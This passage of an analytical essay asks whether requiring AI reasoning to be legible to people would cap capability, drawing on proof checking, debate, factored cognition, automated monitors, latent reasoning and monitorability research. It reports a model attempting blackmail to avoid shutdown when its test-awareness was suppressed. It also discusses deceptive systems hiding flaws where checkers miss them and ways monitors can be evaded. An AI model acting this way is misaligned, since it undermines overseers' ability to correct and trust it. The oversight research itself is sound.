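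Supporters of the requirement can reply that people have other grounds for trusting one another. People know how others typically fail, and they can hold them to account. Hospital managers know that surgeons make more mistakes when exhausted, so they can limit surgeons' hours, and they can dismiss a surgeon who is negligent.

Familiarity with human failings is an advantage because people change slowly, so a new surgeon will probably fail in much the same ways as the last. Developers replace AI models every few months, and a new model may fail in new ways. But a developer can test a model on a million cases, far more than any surgeon will ever see. Such testing could make up for much of the unfamiliarity if models behaved the same way outside tests.

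A model that behaves well in tests may not behave well elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 trials. When they suppressed the internal states that represented the situation as a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Nanda cautions that suppressing words can influence what a model writes more directly, so the experiment may overstate the effect of recognising a test. Even so, we seem to learn less from the good test record of a model that can recognise tests than from a surgeon's good surgical record.

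Accountability is a weaker reason to treat models differently from people. Dismissing a model means little, but the law can make its developer or the hospital pay for the harm it does, much as it can with a drug whose mechanism nobody fully understands. That liability encourages them to be careful. It fails when the harm is too great for anyone to compensate, but punishing a person wouldn't remedy such harm either.

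The reply justifies more caution about a machine's unexplained reasoning than about a surgeon's, at least for now. But if a reliable record and someone to hold responsible are enough to excuse the surgeon from explaining, a developer who could provide both would have a good case for the same exemption. Supporters of the requirement would then need another reason for it, such as the chance to catch a harmful plan before the system carries it out.

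The comparison with experts also suggests that a strict requirement could limit AI at quite a low level of capability. If a radiologist recognises a tumour from a pattern that nobody can describe briefly, a system that relies on the same pattern fails the requirement even if it is no better than she is. To pass, it would have to reach the same accuracy using features that people can learn, and such features may not exist.

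### A lag or a cap

Where people can learn the new concepts, the size of the lag depends on how quickly systems produce them. In Go, most of the measurable improvement came within two years. Chess and Go are favourable cases because a learner can generate as many examples as she likes and soon see whether a move works. In biology, people might need years of experiments before they were confident that they understood an unfamiliar concept.

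If AI systems produce concepts faster than people can learn them, people fall further behind. They can divide the work, with one group learning the concepts for designing drugs and another those for designing chips, but this doesn't help when the concepts build on one another. If the 500th concept makes sense only to someone who has learned the previous 499, one person has to learn them all, which may take longer than a working life. Teachers can shorten the learning, as they have in mathematics, where students now learn in a year what took centuries to discover. But they can do this only to the extent that shorter explanations exist.

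The evidence so far supports a lag. None of these studies found a useful concept that people could not learn. But the chess study selected concepts that could be taught, and the Jacobian lens can only find concepts that have names, so neither was likely to find one. A cap remains possible in any field where performance keeps improving as descriptions grow beyond what a person can learn. The amount to learn would then be a bigger problem than the strangeness of the machine's ideas.

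## Reasoning too long or too plentiful for people to check

An AI system can write an argument too long for anyone to finish, even if it uses only concepts that people already have. It can also write short arguments faster than people can read them. More readers or more time would help with both problems, so it isn't obvious that either would put a ceiling on capability. Whether either would depends partly on what it takes to follow an argument.

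### Following every step and grasping the whole

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with the help of a computer that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. This is the four-colour theorem. They argued by contradiction. If any map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. They listed more than 1,400 arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that it can't contain any, because replacing the arrangement with a simpler one would give a smaller map, and any four-colouring of the smaller map could be turned into a four-colouring of the original.

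Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem relies on a list of arrangements of countries. They did much of the work on the list by hand, but testing the arrangements took more than 1,000 hours of computer time. A ring of 14 countries surrounds each of the largest arrangements, and this ring has 199,291 essentially different colourings. At a minute per colouring, a person would need about 20 months of full-time work to check a single arrangement.

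The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979) that no mathematician had surveyed the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, or ever would. To survey a proof is to go through it from beginning to end and see for oneself that it holds. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who have a genius called Simon. At first Simon gives them proofs they can follow. Later he gives only his word, and they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, except that people have good evidence that computers are reliable. Because this evidence comes from physics and engineering, he concluded that the theorem rests partly on experiment.

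Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is only how people find out that they have one, and that computers give them another way. This may settle whether Appel and Haken had a proof, but not whether people can follow it, as a legibility requirement would demand.

A reader can grasp the strategy of the four-colour proof in an afternoon, but checking every colouring would take far longer, and could be done without understanding the strategy. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, points out that the computer relied on a human strategy, and that a person with enough time could in principle have done its part too. In 1997 Neil Robertson and colleagues published a proof with only 633 arrangements. Even if all 633 were as large as the largest, a thousand people could check them in about a year at a minute per colouring. A rule requiring one person to check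 every step would therefore exclude the proof, but letting a large team share the checking would allow it, at great expense.

### What a proof checker certifies

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing each, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics.

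In Lean, people write the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step obeys the rules of logic. Anyone who trusts the kernel can skip reading the proof. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is about 230,000 lines of Lean, according to Liu. A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced in November, reportedly has about 17 million. At ten seconds a line, reading the Navier–Stokes proof would take four months of full-time work, and reading the Riemann proof would take nearly 24 years.

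People still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, because the kernel doesn't check whether the formal theorem is the one its author intended. This takes much less time than reading the proof. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that links each hypothesis of a Lean theorem to the matching assumption in the original paper. For one paper, whose formalization has about 26,000 lines of Lean, an author could confirm the assumptions one by one without reading the formal proofs.

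Lean checks only the proof written in Lean, which may differ from the one in the manuscript. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The statement is true, but their proof incorrectly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write this proof in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took this as approval of the original proof would have believed a false step.

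They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. To bound a certain function and its first *m* derivatives, the written proof uses *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5, which makes it a weaker result, and its proof uses a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

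The written proof may be readable without faithfully describing the reasoning that Lean certified. This does limited harm in mathematics, because the theorem is true whichever proof people read. But when an AI agent moves money or changes software, there is usually no comparable proof that its actions are sound. If its written reasoning differs from the reasoning behind those actions, people may have no other guarantee.

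A certificate also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) observes that machine-generated proofs can pass every test and still lack the extra understanding that people produce when they work out a proof themselves. A mathematician might use that understanding to solve a related problem, and an overseer might use it to predict what a system will do next.

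### How mathematicians received the manuscripts

An OpenAI representative said that about half the results had gone out without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

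Mathematicians have been slow to read the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in number theory, his own field, and found seven of note and only one verified in Lean (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the abstracts overwhelming to go through, as they fill about 40 pages. Some manuscripts run to 170 or 200 pages, with nested limits and many parameters (Xie, *What the Machine Invented*, 2026). Melissa Lee of Monash University described a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems (Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026). He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

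Some of this difficulty may come from bad writing. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI rubbish. People edited one of the most prominent, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it more readable. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that a person who had proved that result would get "an instant Fields Medal". Liu reports that when an OpenAI model in May disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, nine mathematicians verified the argument and wrote an explanation of it. So experts can understand at least some of what these models produce when they think it is worth the effort.

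If checking each manuscript took a specialist a month, checking all 722 would take about 60 years of work, which 300 specialists could do in under three months. The specialists would have to be in the right fields, and many are busy with other work. Still, it seems people could check them all, provided the model didn't produce another 722 in the meantime.

### Thirty thousand agents

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were running at once on one of its internal platforms. Suppose that each agent writes 2,250 words a minute, and that a person reads 250. Each agent then keeps nine readers busy:

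```
30,000 agents × 2,250 words a minute = 67.5 million words a minute
67.5 million ÷ 250 = 270,000 people reading at any moment
```

The agents run day and night, so a company needs 4.2 employees working 40 hours each to keep one reader on duty for all 168 hours of the week.

| Share of the text that people read | Readers at any moment | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 270,000 | 1,134,000 |
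| 10% | 27,000 | 113,400 |
| 1% | 2,700 | 11,340 |
| 0.1% | 270 | 1,134 |

The writing speed is an assumption, and agents spend some of their time waiting for other programs to finish. If they wrote for only a tenth of the time, the company would need a tenth of the readers. But 250 words a minute is a reading speed for ordinary prose. Someone checking a difficult argument might read only 25, and the company would then need as many readers as before.

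Having people read everything an agent writes would be expensive. An agent writing 2,250 words a minute around the clock would need about 38 employees to read its output, at a cost of $1.9 million a year if each is paid $50,000. The agent would produce about 1.6 billion tokens in that year, which would cost about $16,000 at $10 per million, so reading the text would cost roughly 120 times as much as producing it. Reading would also cause delays when one person has to follow an argument from start to finish, because an agent that reasons for a full day produces 27 working days of reading.

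A developer can hire 38 people to read one agent's work, so the reading load doesn't cap what a single agent can do. But if the most capable system turns out to be a million agents working together, a rule that people read everything would require 38 million readers. Readers who each see one agent's work could also easily miss what the agents are doing jointly.

### Splitting the reasoning into pieces

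Factored cognition, an approach that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano helped to develop, is based on dividing the reading among more people. It splits a large task into pieces small enough for one person to do or judge without knowing much about the rest. Someone also has to check the splitting, but people can split that task in the same way.

More pieces mean more chances of missing an error. Suppose that 1% of the steps in an argument contain a flaw, and that each reader misses a tenth of the flaws, independently of the other readers. With r readers for every step, the expected number of flaws that everyone misses in n steps is

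```
n × 0.01 × 0.1^r
```

For 10,000 steps, four readers per step bring this down to 0.01. For a million steps, it takes six. An argument 100 times as long therefore needs 150 times as much reading. On these assumptions, the reading required grows faster than the argument's length, but no argument is too long for the method to work.

The assumption that readers miss flaws independently is doubtful. A flaw that one competent reader misses is often hard to see, so the next reader will probably miss it too. A deceptive AI system would put its flaws where readers are likely to miss them.

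Other flaws appear only when someone checks the pieces together. The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that two others had borrowed. A reader assigned to one of those two and told to assume the borrowed construction was correct could have approved every line. Reasoning that builds on years of specialised learning may also be impossible to split into pieces for different people to check.

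Even when splitting the reasoning among many checkers works, nobody may understand the whole. A thousand people might each confirm one step of a plan without knowing what the plan was for. This would meet a legibility requirement that only calls for each step to be checked, but it probably wouldn't satisfy supporters who want to catch harmful plans.

### Checking as easier than finding

A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Much of mathematics and programming is also easier to check than to do, so people can often judge work they couldn't have done. But checking isn't always easier. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. People find work easiest to check when its author has tried to help them.

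In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. It picks some of its questions at random, so the prover can't prepare a consistent set of lies. Adi Shamir showed in 1990 that such a checker can verify many claims that are thought to have no short written proof. For example, it could confirm which player can force a win in a large version of a board game without examining every possible game.

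In "AI safety via debate" (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person judges which has won. If one debater makes a false claim, the other picks out the part that is wrong and the first has to defend it. They repeat this until the disputed point is small enough for the judge to settle. An argument with a million steps, divided into ten parts at each round, is reduced to a single step after six rounds. In theory, with perfect debaters, the judge can correctly answer questions far harder than any she could settle by reading one debater's case.

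Another experiment tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that was given only a few pixels. With six random pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, each trying to win the argument, it was right 88.9% of the time. But the debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, and real arguments offer many more ways to mislead.

Debate depends on the honest debater being able to find the flaw in its opponent's argument. Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater could present a long argument that it knew was wrong somewhere, without knowing where. The honest debater can't find the flaw either, so it can't point it out. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in "Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" (2025). One system divides its claim into smaller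 claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The second system doesn't have to find the flaw, as long as the first can't show that its estimates are off. The guarantee holds only if small errors in the estimates don't change the final answer, but in a long chain of reasoning they may well change it.

"Debate is efficient with your time" (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, proves that the number of bits a debate's judge must inspect can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the size of the computation in dispute. For a computation of a trillion steps, this is about 40 bits. The volume of text would therefore hardly matter if people's disagreements could be reduced to bits and judges never made mistakes.

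After a debate, the judge has followed only one path through the argument. She accepts the rest because a capable opponent had every reason to attack it but attacked something else. This may be a good reason to believe the answer, but she hasn't followed all the reasoning behind it.

### AI systems that read for people

The obvious way to deal with 67.5 million words a minute is to leave most of the reading to automated monitors like the one Korbak and colleagues describe. Xie relied on AI systems for a first reading of 38 families of OpenAI's results, describing the main ideas of each so that people would know where to start. (He doesn't vouch for the proofs.)

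Suppose an AI reader goes through 10,000 pages of reasoning and reports that they contain nothing dangerous. The person who receives the report can follow it without having followed the pages themselves, so whether she knows anything about them depends on whether the AI reader is competent and honest. She is in the position of the Martians in Tymoczko's story, with the AI reader as Simon. A rule that allows such reports requires people to have grounds for trusting the AI reader, rather than to follow the reasoning themselves.

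People can have very good grounds for trusting a machine to check reasoning that they can't check themselves. They trust Lean's kernel, which checks formal proofs, because it is small, does one precisely defined job, and does it the same way every time. A language model has none of these advantages, so the evidence for trusting it has to come from its track record.

AI review may be less reliable than its record suggests. Liu reports that three AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra, reviewed a number theory manuscript for 12 rounds without finding an error that another system, OSVerify, then found. (Liu presents OSVerify as his own group's work, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.) Twelve favourable reviews are much weaker evidence than they seem if the reviewers have the same blind spots. AI reviewers can also reject correct work. When Lee asked ChatGPT about the October manuscripts, it called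 at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination". Someone who can't check the proof can't tell which of OpenAI's models made the mistake.

People can test an AI reader by checking a random sample of its work. If they read 3,000 passages of 1,000 words each, which takes about 200 hours, and find that the AI missed nothing, they can be 95% confident that it misses a problem in fewer than one passage in 1,000. But the 30,000 agents would write about 97 million such passages a day, so even that rate would allow missed problems in up to 97,000 passages a day. The test shows that the reader catches common faults, but it gives very little assurance that the reader would catch a single disastrous plan, particularly if the system that wrote the plan had learned what the reader tends to miss.

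Changing the rule in this way can raise or remove the limit on capability, because the speed and patience of human readers no longer matter. The limit then depends on how good an AI reader people can justify trusting. It might turn out to be lower or higher than before, and it rises as people get better at testing AI systems.

### Whether people can check a decisive plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, doubts that any of this would work where it matters most. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), he claims that no output of an advanced AI could both save the world and be safe to use because people had checked it first. By saving the world he means a decisive step, such as one that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His reasoning has roughly three premises:

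1. If people can't already take the decisive step themselves, a plan for taking it must use something about the world that the AI knows and they don't.
2. People who lack this knowledge can't work out everything the plan would do.
3. To know that a plan is safe, people have to work out everything it would do, because its author may be trying to fool them.

The first premise is plausible, except where people know what to do and lack only the labour. The second is weaker, because people may be able to learn what they don't yet know. The AI could explain the new fact and suggest an experiment to confirm it, just as someone with a surprising proof can show each step to a person who would never have found it. Yudkowsky could answer that a proof is either valid or not, while a plan's outcome can depend on things that neither the AI nor the experimenters have thought of. A small experiment also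 may not show what happens when someone carries out the plan everywhere at once.

Requiring people to foresee everything is too strict for ordinary life. Engineers approve bridges without predicting every effect on local traffic, because they only have to rule out collapse and a few other disasters. A hostile agent, unlike a bridge, can look for a disaster that people forgot to rule out. Yudkowsky points out that nobody could guarantee safety against a hostile person as clever as themselves, let alone a cleverer one. His third premise therefore seems reasonable for a system that is working against its checkers, but far too strong for one that isn't. People can't tell from the plan alone which kind of system they have.

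Christiano, in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" (2022), rejects the idea that safety depends on a single decisive act. He expects AI systems to do large projects by combining many smaller tasks with quick feedback, and thinks they could reduce the danger through ordinary contributions, such as safety research and demonstrations of the risk. People can test a better method for detecting deception on systems they have deliberately trained to deceive, without needing to foresee its effect on the whole world. This reply is strong if the contributions stay small enough to judge and add up to enough protection, but Yudkowsky thinks they won't.

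Even if Yudkowsky is right, requiring legible reasoning doesn't necessarily limit an AI's capability. It would if people had to foresee all the consequences of a system's actions, because no decisive plan could meet that standard. But most supporters ask only that people can follow why the system chose its action. A plan could meet this weaker standard and still have effects that nobody foresaw, so the requirement could allow the systems that worry Yudkowsky.

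## What it costs a model to reason in readable words

A model may lose capability by having to put its reasoning into words, however patient its readers are. Some reasoning might be impossible to express in words, or expressing it might be slow and take much more computation. Theorists have gone a long way towards ruling out the first possibility. They know much less about the second, so researchers have to use experiments to estimate how much time and computation it adds.

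### What a transformer gains by writing

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much computing power a transformer of fixed depth gains by writing intermediate steps before answering. The gain depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the length of the input.

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a small fixed depth can solve |
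| About log n | Slightly more, but not whether a network of one-way streets has a route from A to B |
| About n | Also anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do as it reads the input |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limit in the first row is proved, but the claim that about log n steps aren't enough to find the route from A to B depends on a standard, unproved conjecture. The last row covers problems whose work grows like n, n² or some other fixed power of n, such as sorting a list or solving a set of linear equations. Theorists treat this class as a rough boundary of what computers can do efficiently.

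In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. It works out what a square of tape now holds by adding up the past moves and finding the last symbol written at that position. It can imitate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field.

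This supports the earlier point that having to write out its reasoning can't by itself limit a model's capability. A model that reasons in neuralese is a program, and running it for a reasonable number of steps takes polynomial time. A transformer that writes its steps could therefore reproduce anything the neuralese model computes.

But the theorem allows the written reasoning to be impractically long. A model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations in one pass. Reproducing that pass with one token per operation would take 200 billion tokens, which would cost $2 million at $10 per million tokens. A much shorter chain of reasoning will usually exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for polynomially many passes is "likely intractable in practice". The theorem also concerns an idealised transformer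 with the right weights, which training may never find.

Reasoning steps written in plain English can still be impossible to follow. Nobody could follow a billion lines like "state 7, wrote 1, moved left".

### Size and depth

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares written steps with two kinds of latent reasoning. One is the looped design described earlier. In the other, the model feeds its last internal vector, a list of numbers, back in as the next input in place of a word. Xu and Sato showed that the number of written steps needed can grow with the total size of a computation, while the number of latent steps need only grow with its depth, the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before.

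A knockout tournament with 1,024 players has 1,023 matches but only ten rounds. A model that writes down the winner of each match needs about 1,023 steps. A large enough latent model can work out a whole round at once, so it needs about ten. With a million players, the first model needs about a million steps and the latent model needs about 20.

Most of this difference is in waiting time. The latent model still has to work out every match, and a looped model reprocesses the whole input on each loop, so it may do more arithmetic in total than the model that writes. Xu and Sato justify counting steps by saying that the two methods take similar time per step. Their result therefore predicts a delay in each answer that grows with the size of the problem. A developer could shorten the delay by having many copies of the model write at once, each recording different matches in the same round.

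Written reasoning also has an advantage over latent reasoning. A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it can estimate a large number by sampling, as a pollster does. Xu and Sato proved that this lets it approximate some counts that their latent models can't compute exactly in reasonable time. Their latent models are deterministic, though, and a developer could presumably add randomness to one. Whether neuralese is strictly more powerful therefore depends on the kind of neuralese.

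### How much fits in a token

People who expect neuralese to win often argue from bandwidth. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 16.6 bits of information, because 2 to the power 16.6 is about 100,000. An internal vector is far larger. If it has 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each, then:

```
one token:    log₂ 100,000        =      16.6 bits
one vector:   8,000 × 16          = 128,000 bits
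ratio:        128,000 / 16.6      ≈   7,700 tokens
```

Readable English carries less than the maximum because much of it is predictable. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter. At that rate, a four-letter token carries about four bits, and writing out a full vector would take 32,000 tokens.

These figures describe what a vector could hold, which may be far more than the model uses. If the next step of an argument depends only on which of 1,000 cases applies, ten bits are enough, and one token can carry them. Much of the vector's other content may be imprecise, repetitive or related to grammar. The bottleneck also applies only to results that have to pass from the model's top layers back to its bottom layers.

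Reasoning in words can even help a model, because writing a word removes small errors. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes latent states as able to hold several possible lines of reasoning, but also as accumulating noise from step to step. In written reasoning, if the model's internal numbers point mostly to 7 and slightly to 8, it writes "7", and the next step starts from exactly 7. If the right answer was 8, the model has discarded the evidence for it. Latent reasoning should therefore be better at exploring alternatives, and written reasoning better at long, exact calculations.

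### Taking the words away

The first widely discussed test came from Meta. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a method for training a small model, GPT-2, to reason by feeding its last internal vector back in as input. Training began with ordinary written solutions and replaced the steps with vectors one stage at a time, until no written reasoning was left.

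They tested it on grade-school maths problems (GSM8k) and on two sets of logic puzzles about invented creatures. The harder set, ProsQA, requires the model to find a path through linked statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus". They also trained two controls in the same stages, one with blank tokens in place of the vectors and one with nothing in their place.

| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
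|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Staged training, blank tokens | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Staged training, nothing added | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |

On the maths problems, Coconut scored ten points higher than the blank tokens, so its vectors carried something useful. Reasoning in words scored almost nine points higher than Coconut, but used 25 tokens per problem instead of eight. When Hao and colleagues shortened the written solutions by removing steps, accuracy fell quickly.

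On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by 19.5 points. The version with nothing added scored 95.5%, 18 points above written reasoning, so nearly all the improvement came without any vectors, and bandwidth can't explain it. Hao and colleagues accept that computing capacity may not be what limits models on these puzzles. A strict legibility requirement would still exclude the version with nothing added, because it reasons within a single pass. For GPT-2 trained in this way, requiring legible reasoning lowers the ProsQA score by about 18 points, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a larger model might write out the right path without difficulty.

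Coconut also had to start from solutions in words to learn to reason without words. Without this staged training, it scored 14.4% on the maths problems, slightly below the model that only gave answers.

Hao and colleagues suggested that Coconut explores several paths at once, because it spread its probability over several options after its first vector. Two later papers give further reasons for caution about this interpretation. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that Coconut relies on shortcuts. When the researchers gave it fewer vectors than usual, it gave the answer without writing out the remaining steps. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) uses the blank-token version as a control because a pattern that looks like search might come from the staged training.

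*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports another re-run of Coconut, in which more latent thinking did not help. Coconut scored 32.65% with both six and 21 vectors and never went above 33.5% in between, while its speed advantage fell from 3.1 times to 1.4 times. If bandwidth were what held written reasoning back, the extra vectors should have helped more.

Recurrent depth has given more encouraging results. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters and found that its performance on reasoning tasks improved, sometimes dramatically, as they increased the number of loops. It learned to do this without written examples of reasoning. They describe the model as a proof of concept and trained only one at scale. Comparing the model with itself at fewer loops shows that latent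 computation is useful, but measuring the disadvantage of reasoning in words would require comparing it with a model that uses the same compute to write out its reasoning.

Looping saves space in the context, the text a model processes as it works. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) lists context use as growing with the length of written reasoning, whereas extra loops add nothing to it. A long context uses memory and can also lead the model to make mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 has a best length of reasoning for each problem, beyond which its performance declines. A developer therefore can't keep raising DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by letting it write more, though a better model may have a higher ceiling.

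### Asking for solutions that others can check

Other experiments keep the reasoning in words and test what happens when developers train a model to make it clear. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports one such experiment, run at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems.

"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" describes a model that was first rewarded only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was right. The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, alongside a much smaller one, the verifier, which judged the prover's solutions. In its "helpful" role, the prover was rewarded for correct solutions that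 convinced the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it was rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on the latest attempts to fool the previous one.

After this training, the model was more accurate than before, and people could judge its helpful solutions as well as they could judge its solutions before the training. But it was less accurate than the model rewarded only for correct answers, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the other, so the checkable model made twice as many mistakes.

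The tax may owe more to the design than to legibility. The prover had to find the answer and present it clearly in the same piece of text. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason however it likes and training a second to turn the result into a clear proof. Kim and Lee tried this with smaller models, and compared the accuracies on 1,024 problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
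| Trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| The same model with a separate translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. It still has to write a second solution, which perhaps doubles the text generated. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and they note that the model in the last row may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

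The translation also may not describe how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it ends with the same answer, even if it gets there by a completely different argument. Such a translation would satisfy a rule that people must be able to check the answer, but not a rule that they must be able to follow the solver's reasoning. Their experiment doesn't measure how meeting the second rule would affect the solver's performance.

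### Where legibility is cheap

The Chinese company DeepSeek found a much smaller loss in performance. Its reasoning models mixed languages during reinforcement learning, so it added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a test of this reward on a model with seven billion parameters. The reward kept the language consistent, whereas the reasoning became steadily more mixed without it. Performance with the reward was comparable in maths and slightly worse in coding.

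This loss in capability appears to be small. But keeping to one language is only part of being legible, since a model can write obscurely in English. The model's gradual drift toward mixing languages without the reward may matter more for the future. If longer training makes mixed language more useful to the model, the same reward could reduce capability more.

For some tasks, requiring reasoning that people can follow may not make a model perform any worse. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in "Stop explaining black box machine learning models" (2019) that people often assume an understandable model must be less accurate when it need not be. She was writing mainly about tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of past offences. One of her examples is a short set of rules about age, sex and criminal history that predicts re-arrest about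 as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that may use more than 130 factors.

Her explanation is that many models often fit such data about equally well, and that when many do, at least one is likely to be simple. The argument is convincing where people have already chosen meaningful columns, but less so for proving theorems or writing software, where the system has to find the useful concepts itself.

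### The monitorability tax

All these experiments used small models or narrow tasks. OpenAI has come closer to measuring the cost for the kind of model that a legibility requirement would apply to. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) tested how well an automated monitor could detect facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated. The monitor's score was the share of positive cases it caught multiplied by the share of negative cases it cleared. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.855, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

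They studied the effect of model size by training a family of models, the largest of which used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the smallest. They trained every model with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how long it thinks. A small model that thought for a long time could often match a larger one that thought briefly. The small model was easier to monitor, probably because it did more of its work in text.

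It also used more compute to reach its answer. Suppose a large model costs four times as much per token as a small one and answers after 1,000 tokens, while the small one needs 8,000 to do equally well. The small model then costs twice as much to run. If it writes twice as fast, the user also waits four times as long. (These numbers are only illustrations.)

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the work, calls this a monitorability tax. It also describes the tax as capability lost at a fixed amount of compute. A developer with extra compute could make the large model even more capable by letting it think for longer. Using that compute on the small model instead gives slightly less capability but much better monitorability. The 2026 conference version of *Monitoring Monitorability* describes the tax as the extra compute needed to keep capability fixed.

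Either way, the model costs more to run and the user waits somewhat longer. But when the largest model is already thinking as long as it usefully can, a smaller one may be unable to match it, however long it thinks. A developer who had to use the smaller model would then have to wait for smaller models to improve before reaching the frontier.

The experiment has other limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, tested capability on tasks similar to those in training, and did not compare waiting times. The monitor was another model, GPT-5 Thinking, so the scores don't measure how well a person could follow the reasoning.

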